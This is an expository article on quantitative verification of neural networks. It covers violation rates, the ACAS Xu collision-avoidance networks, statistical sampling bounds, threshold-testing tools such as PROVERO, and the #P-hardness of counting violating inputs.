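# Counting the inputs on which a neural network violates a property

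## From whether a violation exists to how many there are

Quantitative verification of a neural network starts with a set of inputs and a condition that the network's output should meet on all of them. It computes how many of the inputs violate the condition, or what fraction of the set they make up. It is a kind of formal verification, which proves statements about programs instead of testing them on examples. Most formal verification of neural networks determines only whether any violating input exists.

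In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked whether violations exist in networks with 300 hidden units, about ten times the size that earlier tools could handle. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) posed the counting question for binarized networks, a restricted class. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) posed it for neural networks in general. The idea is slightly older, since FairSquare, a 2017 tool for checking fairness, already bounded probabilities over networks with one or two hidden units.

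### Networks, properties and the yes-or-no answer

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed non-linear function. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0. If V is the vector of values in one layer, the next layer's values are ReLU(WV + B), where W is the weight matrix and B is the vector of biases. The output layer usually omits the ReLU so that outputs can be negative. Because ReLU is linear on either side of zero, a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of its input space, and several counting methods rely on this.

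A binarized network has weights of +1 or −1, and each of its units outputs a single bit. For instance, a unit with weights +1, −1 and +1 outputs 1 when x1 − x2 + x3 is positive. If x1, x2 and x3 are each +1 or −1, this happens for four of the eight possible inputs. Binarized networks take little memory and run fast, which suits them to embedded devices. They also suit counting, because n input bits allow only 2^n inputs. But as Marzari and colleagues point out, binarizing an ordinary network does not in general preserve its violating inputs, so a count on the binarized copy does not apply to the original.

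A property ties a region of inputs to a condition on the outputs. Marzari and colleagues write a verification problem as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is the trained network, the precondition P defines the input region, and the postcondition Q is a condition on the output. The input region is typically a box in which each input lies between two limits. Q usually describes the bad outcome, the negation of what the engineer wants. If the output should never exceed 0, then Q is "the output is above 0". This convention is easy to misread, and anyone who writes the desired behaviour into Q by mistake will count the safe inputs instead of the violations.

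A decision verifier takes the triple and searches for an input x that satisfies P and whose output satisfies Q. If it finds one, it returns SAT (for "satisfiable") along with the input, which serves as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, it returns UNSAT. An UNSAT from a sound verifier establishes that the property holds at all of the infinitely many points in the box, which no amount of testing could do. A SAT establishes that at least one input violates the property, but not how many do.

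The following network, small enough to check by hand, is the running example from here on. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The region is the unit square, where x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and an input violates the property when N is above 0. At (1, 0) the hidden units output 0 and 1, so N = −1 and the property holds. At (0.5, 1) they output 0.5 and 0, so N = 0.5 and the property fails. A decision verifier could return the verdict SAT with this point or any other violating point. The violating inputs fill exactly 3/8 of the square (derived later), but the verdict would be the same if they filled a thousandth of it.

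The contrast can be arbitrarily large. Suppose two more networks on the same square each fail wherever their output is 0 or more. The first outputs ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 2, which reaches 0 only at the corner (1, 1). The second outputs ReLU(x1) − 1/2, which is 0 or more on the whole right half of the square. A decision verifier returns SAT for both. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) argues for counting for the same reason, that a yes-or-no tool cannot distinguish an "unsafe" network with a small pocket of violations around the counterexample from one whose violations are spread widely.

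### The violation rate

The #DNN-Verification problem is the counting version of the decision problem. (DNN stands for deep neural network, and "#" is the customary mark of a counting problem.) Marzari and colleagues define it on the same triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩. The answer is the number of elements in the set of violating inputs,

Γ = {x : P(x) and Q(N(x))}.

For most purposes the share is more useful than the raw number, so they divide by the number of inputs in the region and call the result the violation rate:

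VR = |Γ| / |{x : P(x)}|.

The formula applies directly to a finite set of inputs. A binarized network with n input bits and no further restriction has 2^n inputs, and the rate is the fraction of them that violate the property. Laying a grid over a continuous region also gives a finite set. Marzari and colleagues do this in their analysis, with a grid as fine as machine precision allows, though they add that their algorithms do not depend on it. The grid's spacing affects the rate. With a step of 0.01, the unit square has 101 × 101 = 10,201 grid points, and the running example violates its property on 3,775 of them, or 37.0%. With a step of 0.1, it does so on 40 of 121, or 33.1%. These figures approach 3/8 (37.5%) as the grid gets finer, but a coarse grid can be off by several percentage points even in two dimensions.

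Unless the inputs are restricted to a grid, a box contains infinitely many points, and so does any violating part of it that has positive volume. The rate is then the volume of Γ divided by the volume of the region. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the "number" of violation points as a portion of the input space. It credits the first attempt to compute such a portion to an earlier tool, ProVe, which overestimates the unsafe part.

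Replacing a count with a volume can cause two problems. First, a set can be non-empty and still have zero volume. The network above that fails only at the corner (1, 1) has a violation rate of 0, yet a decision verifier rightly returns SAT. A rate of 0 over a continuous region is therefore a weaker statement than UNSAT. Second, the rate can depend on whether a violation means an output "above 0" or "0 or more". In the running example, both hidden units output 0 wherever x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2. This region is a triangle of area 1/4, and N is exactly 0 throughout it. If outputs of exactly 0 also counted as violations, the rate would rise from 3/8 to 5/8. One could usually ignore the boundary case for a smooth function, but ReLU networks often have flat regions like this one.

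The most general definition replaces volume with probability. The engineer supplies a distribution over the inputs, and the violation rate is the probability that an input drawn from it violates the property. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses this definition and treats #DNN-Verification as the special case in which all inputs in the region are equally likely. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses inputs subject to random disturbances and computes a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe, which is one minus the violation rate.

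The input distribution can affect the violation rate as much as the network does. In the running example, the rate is 3/8 when x1 and x2 are both uniform. If x1 stays uniform but x2 has density 2·x2, which makes large values more likely, the rate rises to 7/12. If x2 instead has density 2(1 − x2), which makes small values more likely, the rate falls to 1/6. The network, the square and the property are the same in all three cases.

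Computing any of these rates exactly is harder than deciding between SAT and UNSAT, so many methods compute a lower and an upper bound instead. Some of these bounds are certain, and others hold only with a stated probability.

### ACAS Xu and its property 2

Many of the counting experiments on ReLU networks use the same set of networks, known as ACAS Xu. They are named after the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, which advises an aircraft to turn or hold course. The system's developers began with a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and it was unclear whether certified avionics hardware had enough memory for it. The neural networks were a possible replacement because they take less than 3 megabytes.

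There are 45 of these networks, according to Katz and colleagues, each with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and five outputs. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The advisory also depends on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and on the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values. Each of the 45 combinations has its own network. For example, N4,3 is the network for the fourth previous advisory ("strong left") and the third time value (5 seconds). The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score marks the best action, whereas in most classifiers the highest score does.

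Property 2, often written φ2, concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower. It covers inputs where the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second. For these inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" should never be the highest of the five, which means that doing nothing should never rank as the worst option, though it need not rank as the best.

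Katz and colleagues checked the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than "clear of conflict". Their verifier returned UNSAT for one of them and SAT for the other 35. (Marzari and colleagues later gave the number of failing networks as 34.) A column of identical verdicts is little help to anyone who wants to know how bad the failures are. The exact rates that Boetius and colleagues list for three of the networks, taken from an earlier counting tool, are more telling:

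| Network | Verdict on property 2 | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | SAT | 1.43% |
| N4,9 | SAT | 0.15% |
| N5,8 | SAT | 2.20% |

The largest rate is almost fifteen times the smallest.

These percentages are shares of the property's region, which is small. In another of Katz and colleagues' properties, the distance ranges from 0 to 60,760 feet, the aircraft's own speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder's speed from 0 to 1,200. If the same limits apply here, property 2 covers about one five-thousandth of the input space. It is also unclear how much the violations matter. Katz and colleagues report that the failures were later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a turn can persist even when the intruder is far off. A violation rate measures departures from the property as written, so it will overstate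 the danger if the property is too strict.

### What a count is for

Baluta and colleagues start from the way designers describe their systems. The usual claim is that a network behaves properly with high probability, and a single counterexample does not refute that. Since training is itself a random process, some bad inputs are to be expected, and the useful question is whether there are many. They take up three cases from security and fairness:

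- How many inputs close to a given image receive a different label? For images made of bits, "close" means that at most k bits differ. Checking them one at a time soon becomes hopeless: a 100-bit image has about 75 million variants with exactly five bits flipped.
- How well does a trojan attack work? Here an attacker has trained the network to give a chosen label to any input that carries a certain pattern, and the count is of the inputs for which the trick succeeds.
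- How often does the prediction stay the same when only a sensitive feature, such as gender, changes?

Marzari and colleagues propose different uses, with control systems in mind. Engineers can use the violation rate to rank networks that all fail a property and pick the safest. A training procedure can try to lower the rate. The rate also estimates the probability of an unsafe action in operation. Marzari and colleagues further suggest adding violating inputs to the training data, and shielding, which means blocking unsafe actions at run time when the input falls in a known violating area.

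Shielding and data selection depend on where the violations are, not just how many there are. So in their paper on safe regions, Marzari and colleagues moved from counting violations to listing the safe and unsafe areas. With this map, an engineer can try to fix the unsafe areas by retraining the network.

A violation rate computed with all inputs equally likely is the probability of failure in service only if inputs are equally likely there too, and for aircraft encounters they surely are not. Ranking networks by violation rate treats every violating input as equally bad, and it makes sense only between candidates for the same job. It would make sense for two differently trained versions of N4,3, but not for the three ACAS Xu networks in the table, because each handles a different combination of previous advisory and separation time.

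For some requirements probabilities are unavoidable. Boetius and colleagues consider demographic parity, a fairness condition on a network that makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It compares how often two groups receive a "yes":

P(yes | disadvantaged group) / P(yes | advantaged group) ≥ γ,

where γ is often set at 0.8. No single applicant can violate this condition, so a decision verifier has no counterexample to look for.

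## Choosing the measure, the guarantee and the sampling baseline

Measuring a violation rate requires deciding how to weight the inputs and how precise and certain the answer must be. These decisions come before the choice of tool, because plain random sampling is enough in many cases, and a specialized counting method is worth using only where sampling fails.

### Grid, volume or distribution

A grid is the right measure when the network's real inputs are discrete, such as bits or pixel values from 0 to 255. The grid count is then the true answer. On a continuous region it is only an approximation, and the running example shows how the error behaves. The violating part of the unit square consists of the points with x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 1, together with those where x1 > x2 > 1/2. If each side of the square has 2k steps, the first group contains k(k + 1) grid points and the second k(k − 1)/2,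 so the grid rate is

k(3k + 1) / (2(2k + 1)²).

For steps of 0.1 (k = 5) and 0.01 (k = 50), this gives the 33.1% and 37.0% found earlier, which are below the volume by roughly half the step. The shortfall comes almost entirely from grid points exactly on the border of the violating area, where N is 0 and the property still holds. Shifting the coarse grid by half a step moves some of its points off the border and gives 35 violating points out of 100. Refining the grid shrinks the error but soon produces too many points to check. With the five inputs of ACAS Xu, a step of 0.01 means more than 10 billion points.

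Volume is the usual measure for a continuous region when the input distribution is unknown, but the resulting violation rate depends heavily on where the region ends. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which an input x violates the property when 1 < |x| ≤ 2. For the same network, half of the inputs within distance 2 of the origin are violations, but only 5% of those within distance 20 are. Volume can also mislead in high dimensions. In a ball around a 28 × 28 image, which has 784 dimensions, 99.96% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius, so the violation rate almost entirely reflects noise at nearly full strength.

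If the engineer supplies an input distribution instead, sampling works with any distribution from which a program can draw independent samples, including by drawing with replacement from a fixed dataset. Counting tools are often less flexible. For example, Baluta and colleagues' method for binarized networks gives every input equal weight, and they left weighted counting to future work.

### What each guarantee allows a user to claim

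In the table, p is the true violation rate and r is the rate a tool reports. The user chooses the tolerance ε, the error probability δ, the threshold θ and the target width of any bounds.

| Guarantee | Formula | What the user may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | r = p | The rate is r |
| Certain bounds | ℓ ≤ p ≤ u | The rate lies between ℓ and u, with no chance of error |
| Probable bounds, relative error | Pr[p/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)p] ≥ 1 − δ | With confidence 1 − δ, r is right to within a factor of 1 + ε |
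| Probable bounds, additive error | Pr[p − ε ≤ r ≤ p + ε] ≥ 1 − δ | With confidence 1 − δ, r is off by at most ε |
| Threshold test | Pr["yes" is returned] ≤ δ whenever p > θ | After a "yes", the rate is at most θ, with confidence 1 − δ |

The two kinds of probable bounds differ most near zero. With an additive error of 0.01, a reported rate of 0.4% is compatible with no violations. With a relative error of ε = 0.8, a reported rate of 0.9% puts the true rate between 0.5% and 1.62%, and the same factor of 1.8 applies to a rate a million times smaller. The relative bound requires the reported rate to be zero exactly when the true rate is zero, so a tool with this guarantee also decides whether any violation exists, except with probability δ. Baluta and colleagues observe that no efficient randomized method can provide this guarantee for all binarized networks unless the complexity classes NP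 and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

The probability in the last three rows is over the tool's random draws, and each run can give a false result with probability up to δ. A user who makes a hundred claims at δ = 0.01 should be prepared for one of them to be false. Li and colleagues faced this problem when they searched for the largest amount of noise that a network tolerates. Each search could involve 22 to 32 tests at 99% confidence, which left only 68–78% confidence in the whole search. Dividing the 1% error allowance among the tests restored 99% confidence but took about 1.5 times as many samples.

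Boetius and colleagues argue that high-risk applications need guaranteed bounds. A method's name does not always show whether it provides them. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits a network's input problem into parts, as methods with guaranteed bounds do, and checks whether the output stays safe with at least 95% probability under Gaussian noise. But in its experiments it estimates the probabilities of the parts by random sampling, so the final verdict holds only with a stated confidence.

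### How many samples an estimate takes

The sampling baseline draws n inputs independently from the chosen distribution, runs the network on each, counts the k violations and computes p̂ = k/n.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error. Let X be 1 for a violating input and 0 otherwise. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

Pr[p̂ − p ≥ ε] ≤ e^(−snε) · (E[e^(s(X − p))])^n.

Hoeffding showed that the expectation is at most e^(s²/8) when X lies between 0 and 1. The choice s = 4ε makes the right-hand side smallest and leaves e^(−2nε²). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so the total error probability is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to at most δ and solving for n gives

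n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = δ = 0.01, n is 26,492. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs, the number of layers or the kind of activation function, so 26,492 samples are enough for both the running example and a network with millions of units.

Hoeffding's bound gives a wider interval than necessary when the rate is far from one half. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024), Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval instead. They examine it for simulated systems, but it applies to any yes-or-no outcome. For k violations in n samples, it runs from the δ/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) to the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). The ACAS Xu network N4,3, for example, violates property 2 at an exact rate of 1.43%, so 26,492 samples should include about 379 violations. Hoeffding's interval is then 0.43%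 to 2.43%, too wide to separate this network from N5,8, whose rate is 2.20%. The Clopper–Pearson interval from the same samples is about 1.25% to 1.63%. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) established that the Clopper–Pearson interval is widest when half of the samples are violations, so a user can still fix n in advance. For ε = δ = 0.01, that takes roughly 17,000 samples.

The interval in most textbooks, p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unsafe here because its width is zero when the sample contains no violations. Suppose the true rate is 1% and a tester draws 50 samples. With probability 0.99^50, about 60%, none of them is a violation and the interval contains only 0. A nominal 90% interval therefore misses the true rate more than half the time. Budde and colleagues found that many statistical model checking tools use unsound methods, often intervals based on this kind of normal approximation.

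Clean samples, those with no violation, give a statistical upper bound on the violation rate. If the rate is p, the chance that n samples are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. After 300 clean samples, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A hundred are not enough, because a network with a 1% violation rate has a 37% chance of producing 100 clean samples.

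The same argument can also use the samples to set the threshold. The smallest output in n draws is a lower bound for at least a fraction R of the region, with confidence 1 − R^n. Covering 99.9% of the region with 99% confidence takes 4,603 draws. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses tolerance limits of this kind to tighten the bounds on individual units inside a network.

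Estimating p with a small relative error takes many samples when violations are rare. The standard deviation of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for small p is about 1/√(np) as a share of p. Reducing this share to 10% requires np = 100, or about a hundred violations. That takes 10,000 samples at a violation rate of 1%, and 100 million at a rate of one in a million. Because 10% is only one standard deviation here, keeping the error within 10% with 95% confidence takes more samples, about 380 million at the one-in-a-million rate.

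### Stopping early without cheating

All of these formulas assume that the tester fixed n before looking at the results. Suppose instead that a tester wants to show a violation rate below 1%, draws 300 samples, and starts a fresh batch whenever a violation appears. If the true rate is 1.2%, each batch has a 2.7% chance of containing no violations. The tester will get such a batch after about 37 tries on average, and will then falsely report a rate below 1% at "95% confidence".

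The same fault can go unnoticed in algorithms that recompute an interval as samples arrive and stop once it is narrow enough. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) report in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that it invalidates the correctness proofs of most earlier work on estimating unknown probabilities in models of step-by-step decisions. One remedy is to plan the checks in advance and divide δ among them. Another is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with probability 1 − δ, so the tester may stop at any time.

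### Testing against a threshold

Often the user only needs assurance that the rate p is below some limit θ. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that addresses this question without access to the network's weights. The user supplies θ, a margin η and an error probability δ. PROVERO should answer "yes" if p ≤ θ and "no" if p > θ + η, each with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

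Estimating p to within η/2 would settle the matter, but at a high price. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, Baluta and colleagues put it at more than 55 million samples. PROVERO saves samples by asking easier questions first. Its basic step takes two values θ1 < θ2, draws

N = (√(3θ1) + √(2θ2))² / (θ2 − θ1)² · ln(1/δ)

samples, and decides between p ≤ θ1 and p > θ2. The squared gap in the denominator makes wide intervals cheap. The procedure then runs as follows:

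1. Test an interval below the threshold, at first (0, θ). A "yes" here proves that p is below θ, and the procedure stops.
2. Test an interval above it, at first (θ + η, 1). A "no" proves that p is above θ + η, and the procedure stops.
3. Halve both intervals towards the threshold and repeat, until their width is down to η.
4. If nothing has settled the question, test (θ, θ + η) and return the result.

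Each test gets an equal share of δ, which keeps the total error probability within the limit. In the paper's example, the true rate p is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.1. A test on (0.03, 0.06) shows only that p is above 0.03, but the next, on (0.15, 0.25), shows that p is above 0.25 and ends the run. At δ = 0.01 per test, the formula gives about 2,140 samples for the first interval and 870 for the second. The last-resort interval, (0.1, 0.101), would take 4.6 million. Baluta and colleagues state that 4,246 samples are required when p is 0.3.

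PROVERO was tested on 38 image classifiers, the largest with about 50 million hidden units, to assess what share of the slightly altered versions of an image change the predicted label. It finished within 2,000 seconds per image on the five large networks, where the decision verifier ERAN always ran out of time. PROVERO failed to reach a verdict in fewer than 5% of cases on the small networks and fewer than 2% on the large ones.

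They report 687 times fewer samples than plain estimation on the small networks and 74 times fewer on the large ones, but their formula for plain estimation, 12·ln(1/δ)/η², gives six times as many samples as Hoeffding's inequality needs for the same decision, 2·ln(1/δ)/η². Against that lower baseline, the savings are about 115-fold and 12-fold. A "yes" establishes only that p is at most θ + η, because either answer is acceptable between θ and θ + η. One of the main settings was θ = 0.0001 with η = 0.001, so a "yes" there means a rate of at most 0.0011, eleven times the nominal threshold.

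ProCerDCL is a direct successor that closes this gap. Li and colleagues built it to check whether a network still gives the same predictions after a compiler has optimized it for particular hardware. It runs one test instead of PROVERO's series of tests. As samples arrive, it updates a confidence interval that stays valid under repeated checking. It returns "yes" once the upper end is at or below θ, and "no" once the lower end is above θ + η. If neither happens before a fixed cap, it returns no verdict. A "yes" now means that p ≤ θ, with error probability at most δ.

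PROVERO offers a looser guarantee than the authors' method, yet it needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples in their paired comparison. When they forced their method to give an answer under PROVERO's looser terms, the ratio fell to about 2.3 or 2.4. They also ran their method 12,000 times on simulated data with known rates. It made no errors in 10,000 runs outside the margin and one error in 2,000 runs inside it. Near the threshold, however, it gave no answer in 88–100% of runs.

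A sequential test needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/θ samples to confirm a rate well below θ. For θ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is about 4,600 samples. The easiest cases in Li and colleagues' compiler checks needed around 12,400, so being able to stop at any time nearly tripled the number of samples. At θ = 0.0001, the easiest cases needed about 129,000 samples, and the hardest group averaged 2 million.

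### When sampling is enough

For a large network, sampling may be the only option. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) makes this case for AI regulation, arguing that statistical checks work on systems whose internals are hidden and scale to modern sizes, though their reliability depends on the sampling distribution. These checks also test the network as it runs, including its rounding errors, which can matter at small violation rates. When Li and colleagues fed inputs to one compiled network one at a time instead of in batches of 256, 4 of 25,088 decisions changed, a larger fraction than some of the rates they were trying to certify.

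Speed limits how many samples are practical. Each sample took about 0.003 seconds on PROVERO's large image networks, so 26,492 samples take 80 seconds and 100 million take three and a half days. An ACAS Xu network needs only about 13,000 multiplications per input, so 100 million runs should take seconds on a modern graphics processor. For networks that small, a counting method that offers only probable bounds is worth using only if it beats sampling at violation rates well below one in a million.

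No number of samples without a violation can prove that the rate is zero. Sampling also can't give certain bounds on a continuous region, because that requires a tool to reason about whole parts of the region at once. A low rate doesn't protect against an attacker, who searches for violating inputs instead of drawing them at random. For very small rates, some methods steer the samples towards violations. Li and colleagues suggest these methods as the next step for compiler checks at rates near one in ten thousand, where their own test still needs millions of runs.

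## Why counting is harder than deciding

Random sampling estimates a violation rate to within a fixed additive error, and the number of samples needed does not grow with the size of the network. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for computing the exact rate, or for estimating it with a small relative error, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that none exists. Under standard assumptions, every fast algorithm for either problem fails on some networks, though it may still work on the network an engineer has trained.

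### Deciding, counting and majority

The standard hard problem is 3SAT, which is to decide whether any of the 2^n assignments to n true-or-false variables makes a given formula true. The formula is an "and" of clauses, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables. Finding such an assignment can take very long, but checking a proposed one is quick. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. Leslie Valiant introduced the class #P in 1979 for the matching counting problems, where the task is to count the certificates. PP is the class of majority problems, where the task is to decide whether more than half of the candidates are certificates.

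| Class | Question about a formula | Question about a network with n binary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Does any assignment satisfy it? | Does any input violate the property? |
| #P | How many assignments satisfy it? | How many inputs violate the property? |
| PP | Do more than half of the assignments satisfy it? | Is the violation rate above 1/2? |

A series of majority questions gives the count, even though each one looks easier than counting. To learn whether a formula F on n variables has more than t satisfying assignments, we can combine it with a second formula G on the same variables that has exactly 2^n − t. A new variable z selects F when true and G when false. The combined formula has 2^(n+1) assignments, and more than half of them satisfy it exactly when F has more than t satisfying assignments. Choosing t to halve the range of possible counts each time gives the exact count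 after about n questions.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. For yes-or-no problems, a reduction only has to preserve whether a solution exists, which isn't enough for counting. A *parsimonious* reduction also preserves the number of solutions, so an algorithm that counts solutions of B can be used to count solutions of A.

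### Turning a formula into a network

The following formula has two clauses and three variables:

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x3).

Write true as 1 and false as 0. The negation of x is then 1 − x. An "or" of three values q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. For the second clause, the values are 1 − x1, 1 − x2 and x3, and the expression simplifies to 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1). Adding the two clauses gives a network with two hidden units:

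N(x1, x2, x3) = 2 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1).

On binary inputs, N is the number of clauses that hold. Let an input violate the property when N is 2.

| x1, x2, x3 | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | N | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
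| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |

The six violating inputs are the six satisfying assignments, and the violation rate is 6/8. The same construction works for any 3SAT formula, with one hidden unit per clause, so a fast method for counting violating inputs would also give a fast method for counting satisfying assignments. Valiant proved that counting satisfying assignments, written #3SAT, is #P-complete.

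Binarized networks can encode clauses too. With true as +1 and false as −1, a unit that outputs +1 when x1 + x2 + x3 + 2 > 0 computes the first clause, because the sum falls to −1 only when all three variables are false. A weight of −1 negates a variable. Leaving a variable out of a clause would require a weight of 0, which binarized networks don't allow. One solution is to input every variable twice, have the property require the two copies to be equal, and give them weights of +1 and −1 in any clause that omits the variable, so that they cancel. Baluta and colleagues proved that quantitative verification of binarized networks is #P-hard, using a parsimonious reduction from counting the satisfying assignments of a CNF formula. When a computer can check the property quickly on any given input, the problem is also in #P, and is therefore #P-complete.

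### Testing the theorem for ReLU networks

Marzari and colleagues state that #DNN-Verification is #P-complete for networks in general. They note that this does not follow from the NP-completeness of the decision problem alone, so they argue that the reduction from 3SAT in Katz and colleagues' 2017 proof is parsimonious. That reduction uses the same pieces as the example above.

The written proof by Marzari and colleagues covers only hardness. Membership in #P depends on which inputs are allowed, because a count of certificates is a whole number and a continuous box can contain infinitely many violating inputs. The theorem is therefore meaningful as a statement about #P only under their assumption that inputs lie on a machine-precision grid. Membership is then easy to show, because the certificate is the list of digits of one input, and a computer can run the network on it exactly in polynomial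 time.

The proof of hardness has a gap. Marzari and colleagues take the inputs to be 0 or 1 "for simplicity" and add that a finer discretization can relax this restriction. They also assert that any input on which the output equals the number of clauses must consist of zeros and ones. This is false for the components they list. In the example, the input (0.5, 0.5, 0) makes both hidden units 0, so N is 2. If each input may be 0, 0.5 or 1, then 19 of the 27 grid points are violations, although the formula has six satisfying assignments. Over the whole unit cube, the violating set has volume 2/3 rather than the 3/4 the formula would give.

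Katz and colleagues had tried to prevent this in 2017 by adding a component for each input that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for some small ε. They claimed that for x between 0 and 1 the sum lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that this claim is wrong. The sum is between 0 and ε for every x between 0 and 1, so the component excludes none of these values. At x = 2ε, for example, both terms are 0. Katz and colleagues corrected the mistake in an extended version of their paper.

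The other half of the 2017 proof, that the decision problem belongs to NP, was also incomplete. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a violating input and running the network on it, but they gave no reason why a violating input with a short description should exist. Sälzer and Lange supplied a reason in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), the expanded version of their work. Their certificate specifies which ReLU units are active. Once that is fixed, the network is linear, and the search for a violating input becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it also has one with a short description.

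This repair does not help with counting, because the certificates are now activation patterns instead of inputs. In the running example on the unit square, the violating inputs lie in two of the four activation regions, but that count is not enough to determine the violation rate of 3/8.

Sälzer and Lange's replacement for the faulty component does help. It is

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

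which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also build a version with a single hidden layer, whose inputs range over the whole unit cube. For the two-clause formula it is

N'(x) = |x1 − 1/2| + |x2 − 1/2| + |x3 − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1),

where two ReLU units compute each absolute value. An input violates the property when N' reaches 3/2. Each absolute value is at most 1/2 and attains it only at 0 or 1, so the output can reach 3/2 only if all three inputs are binary and both clauses hold. The cube contains infinitely many points, and exactly six of them are violations. Sälzer and Lange wanted a result about deciding, but their construction matches solutions one to one and so preserves the count as well.

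The argument of Marzari and colleagues therefore proves the counting theorem for binary inputs. For finer grids that contain 0 and 1, the argument holds only with the repaired component. Both versions require a finite set of inputs, each with a short description. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer, so restricting depth alone does not make counting easy.

### How far approximation helps

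The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to harder classes of questions that alternate "is there" and "for all", such as whether some setting of the first ten inputs makes a network safe for all values of the rest. In 1991, Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to #P counts can answer every question in the hierarchy. Access to PP answers is also enough, since the algorithm can recover a count by asking majority questions. If an algorithm could compute exact counts with a polynomial number of yes-or-no calls to a decision verifier, the hierarchy would collapse to one of its lowest levels, which most complexity theorists doubt.

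Approximate counting is much easier in this sense. Larry Stockmeyer's 1983 work on approximate counting led to a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that estimates any #P count to within a factor of 1 + ε, using an NP oracle, a subroutine that solves any NP problem in one step. The algorithm adds random constraints that each remove about half of the solutions, and uses the oracle to check whether any remain. Copying the problem makes a crude estimate more precise. If a formula has M satisfying assignments, eight copies of it on separate variables together have M^8. Estimating M^8 to within a factor of 2 therefore gives M to within a factor of the eighth root of 2, about 1.09.

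No NP oracle exists, but SAT solvers stand in for one on many practical formulas, and this is how approximate counting becomes usable for binarized networks. The oracle can't be dropped. Suppose an ordinary randomized algorithm estimated the number of violating inputs with a relative error of ε in polynomial time. Such an estimate is 0 exactly when the count is 0, so the algorithm could solve 3SAT as follows:

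1. Turn the formula into a network and estimate the count. If the estimate is 0, answer "no".
2. Set x1 to true and estimate again. If the estimate is 0, set x1 to false instead.
3. Do the same for each remaining variable, keeping the values already chosen.
4. Check the resulting assignment, and answer "yes" only if it satisfies the formula.

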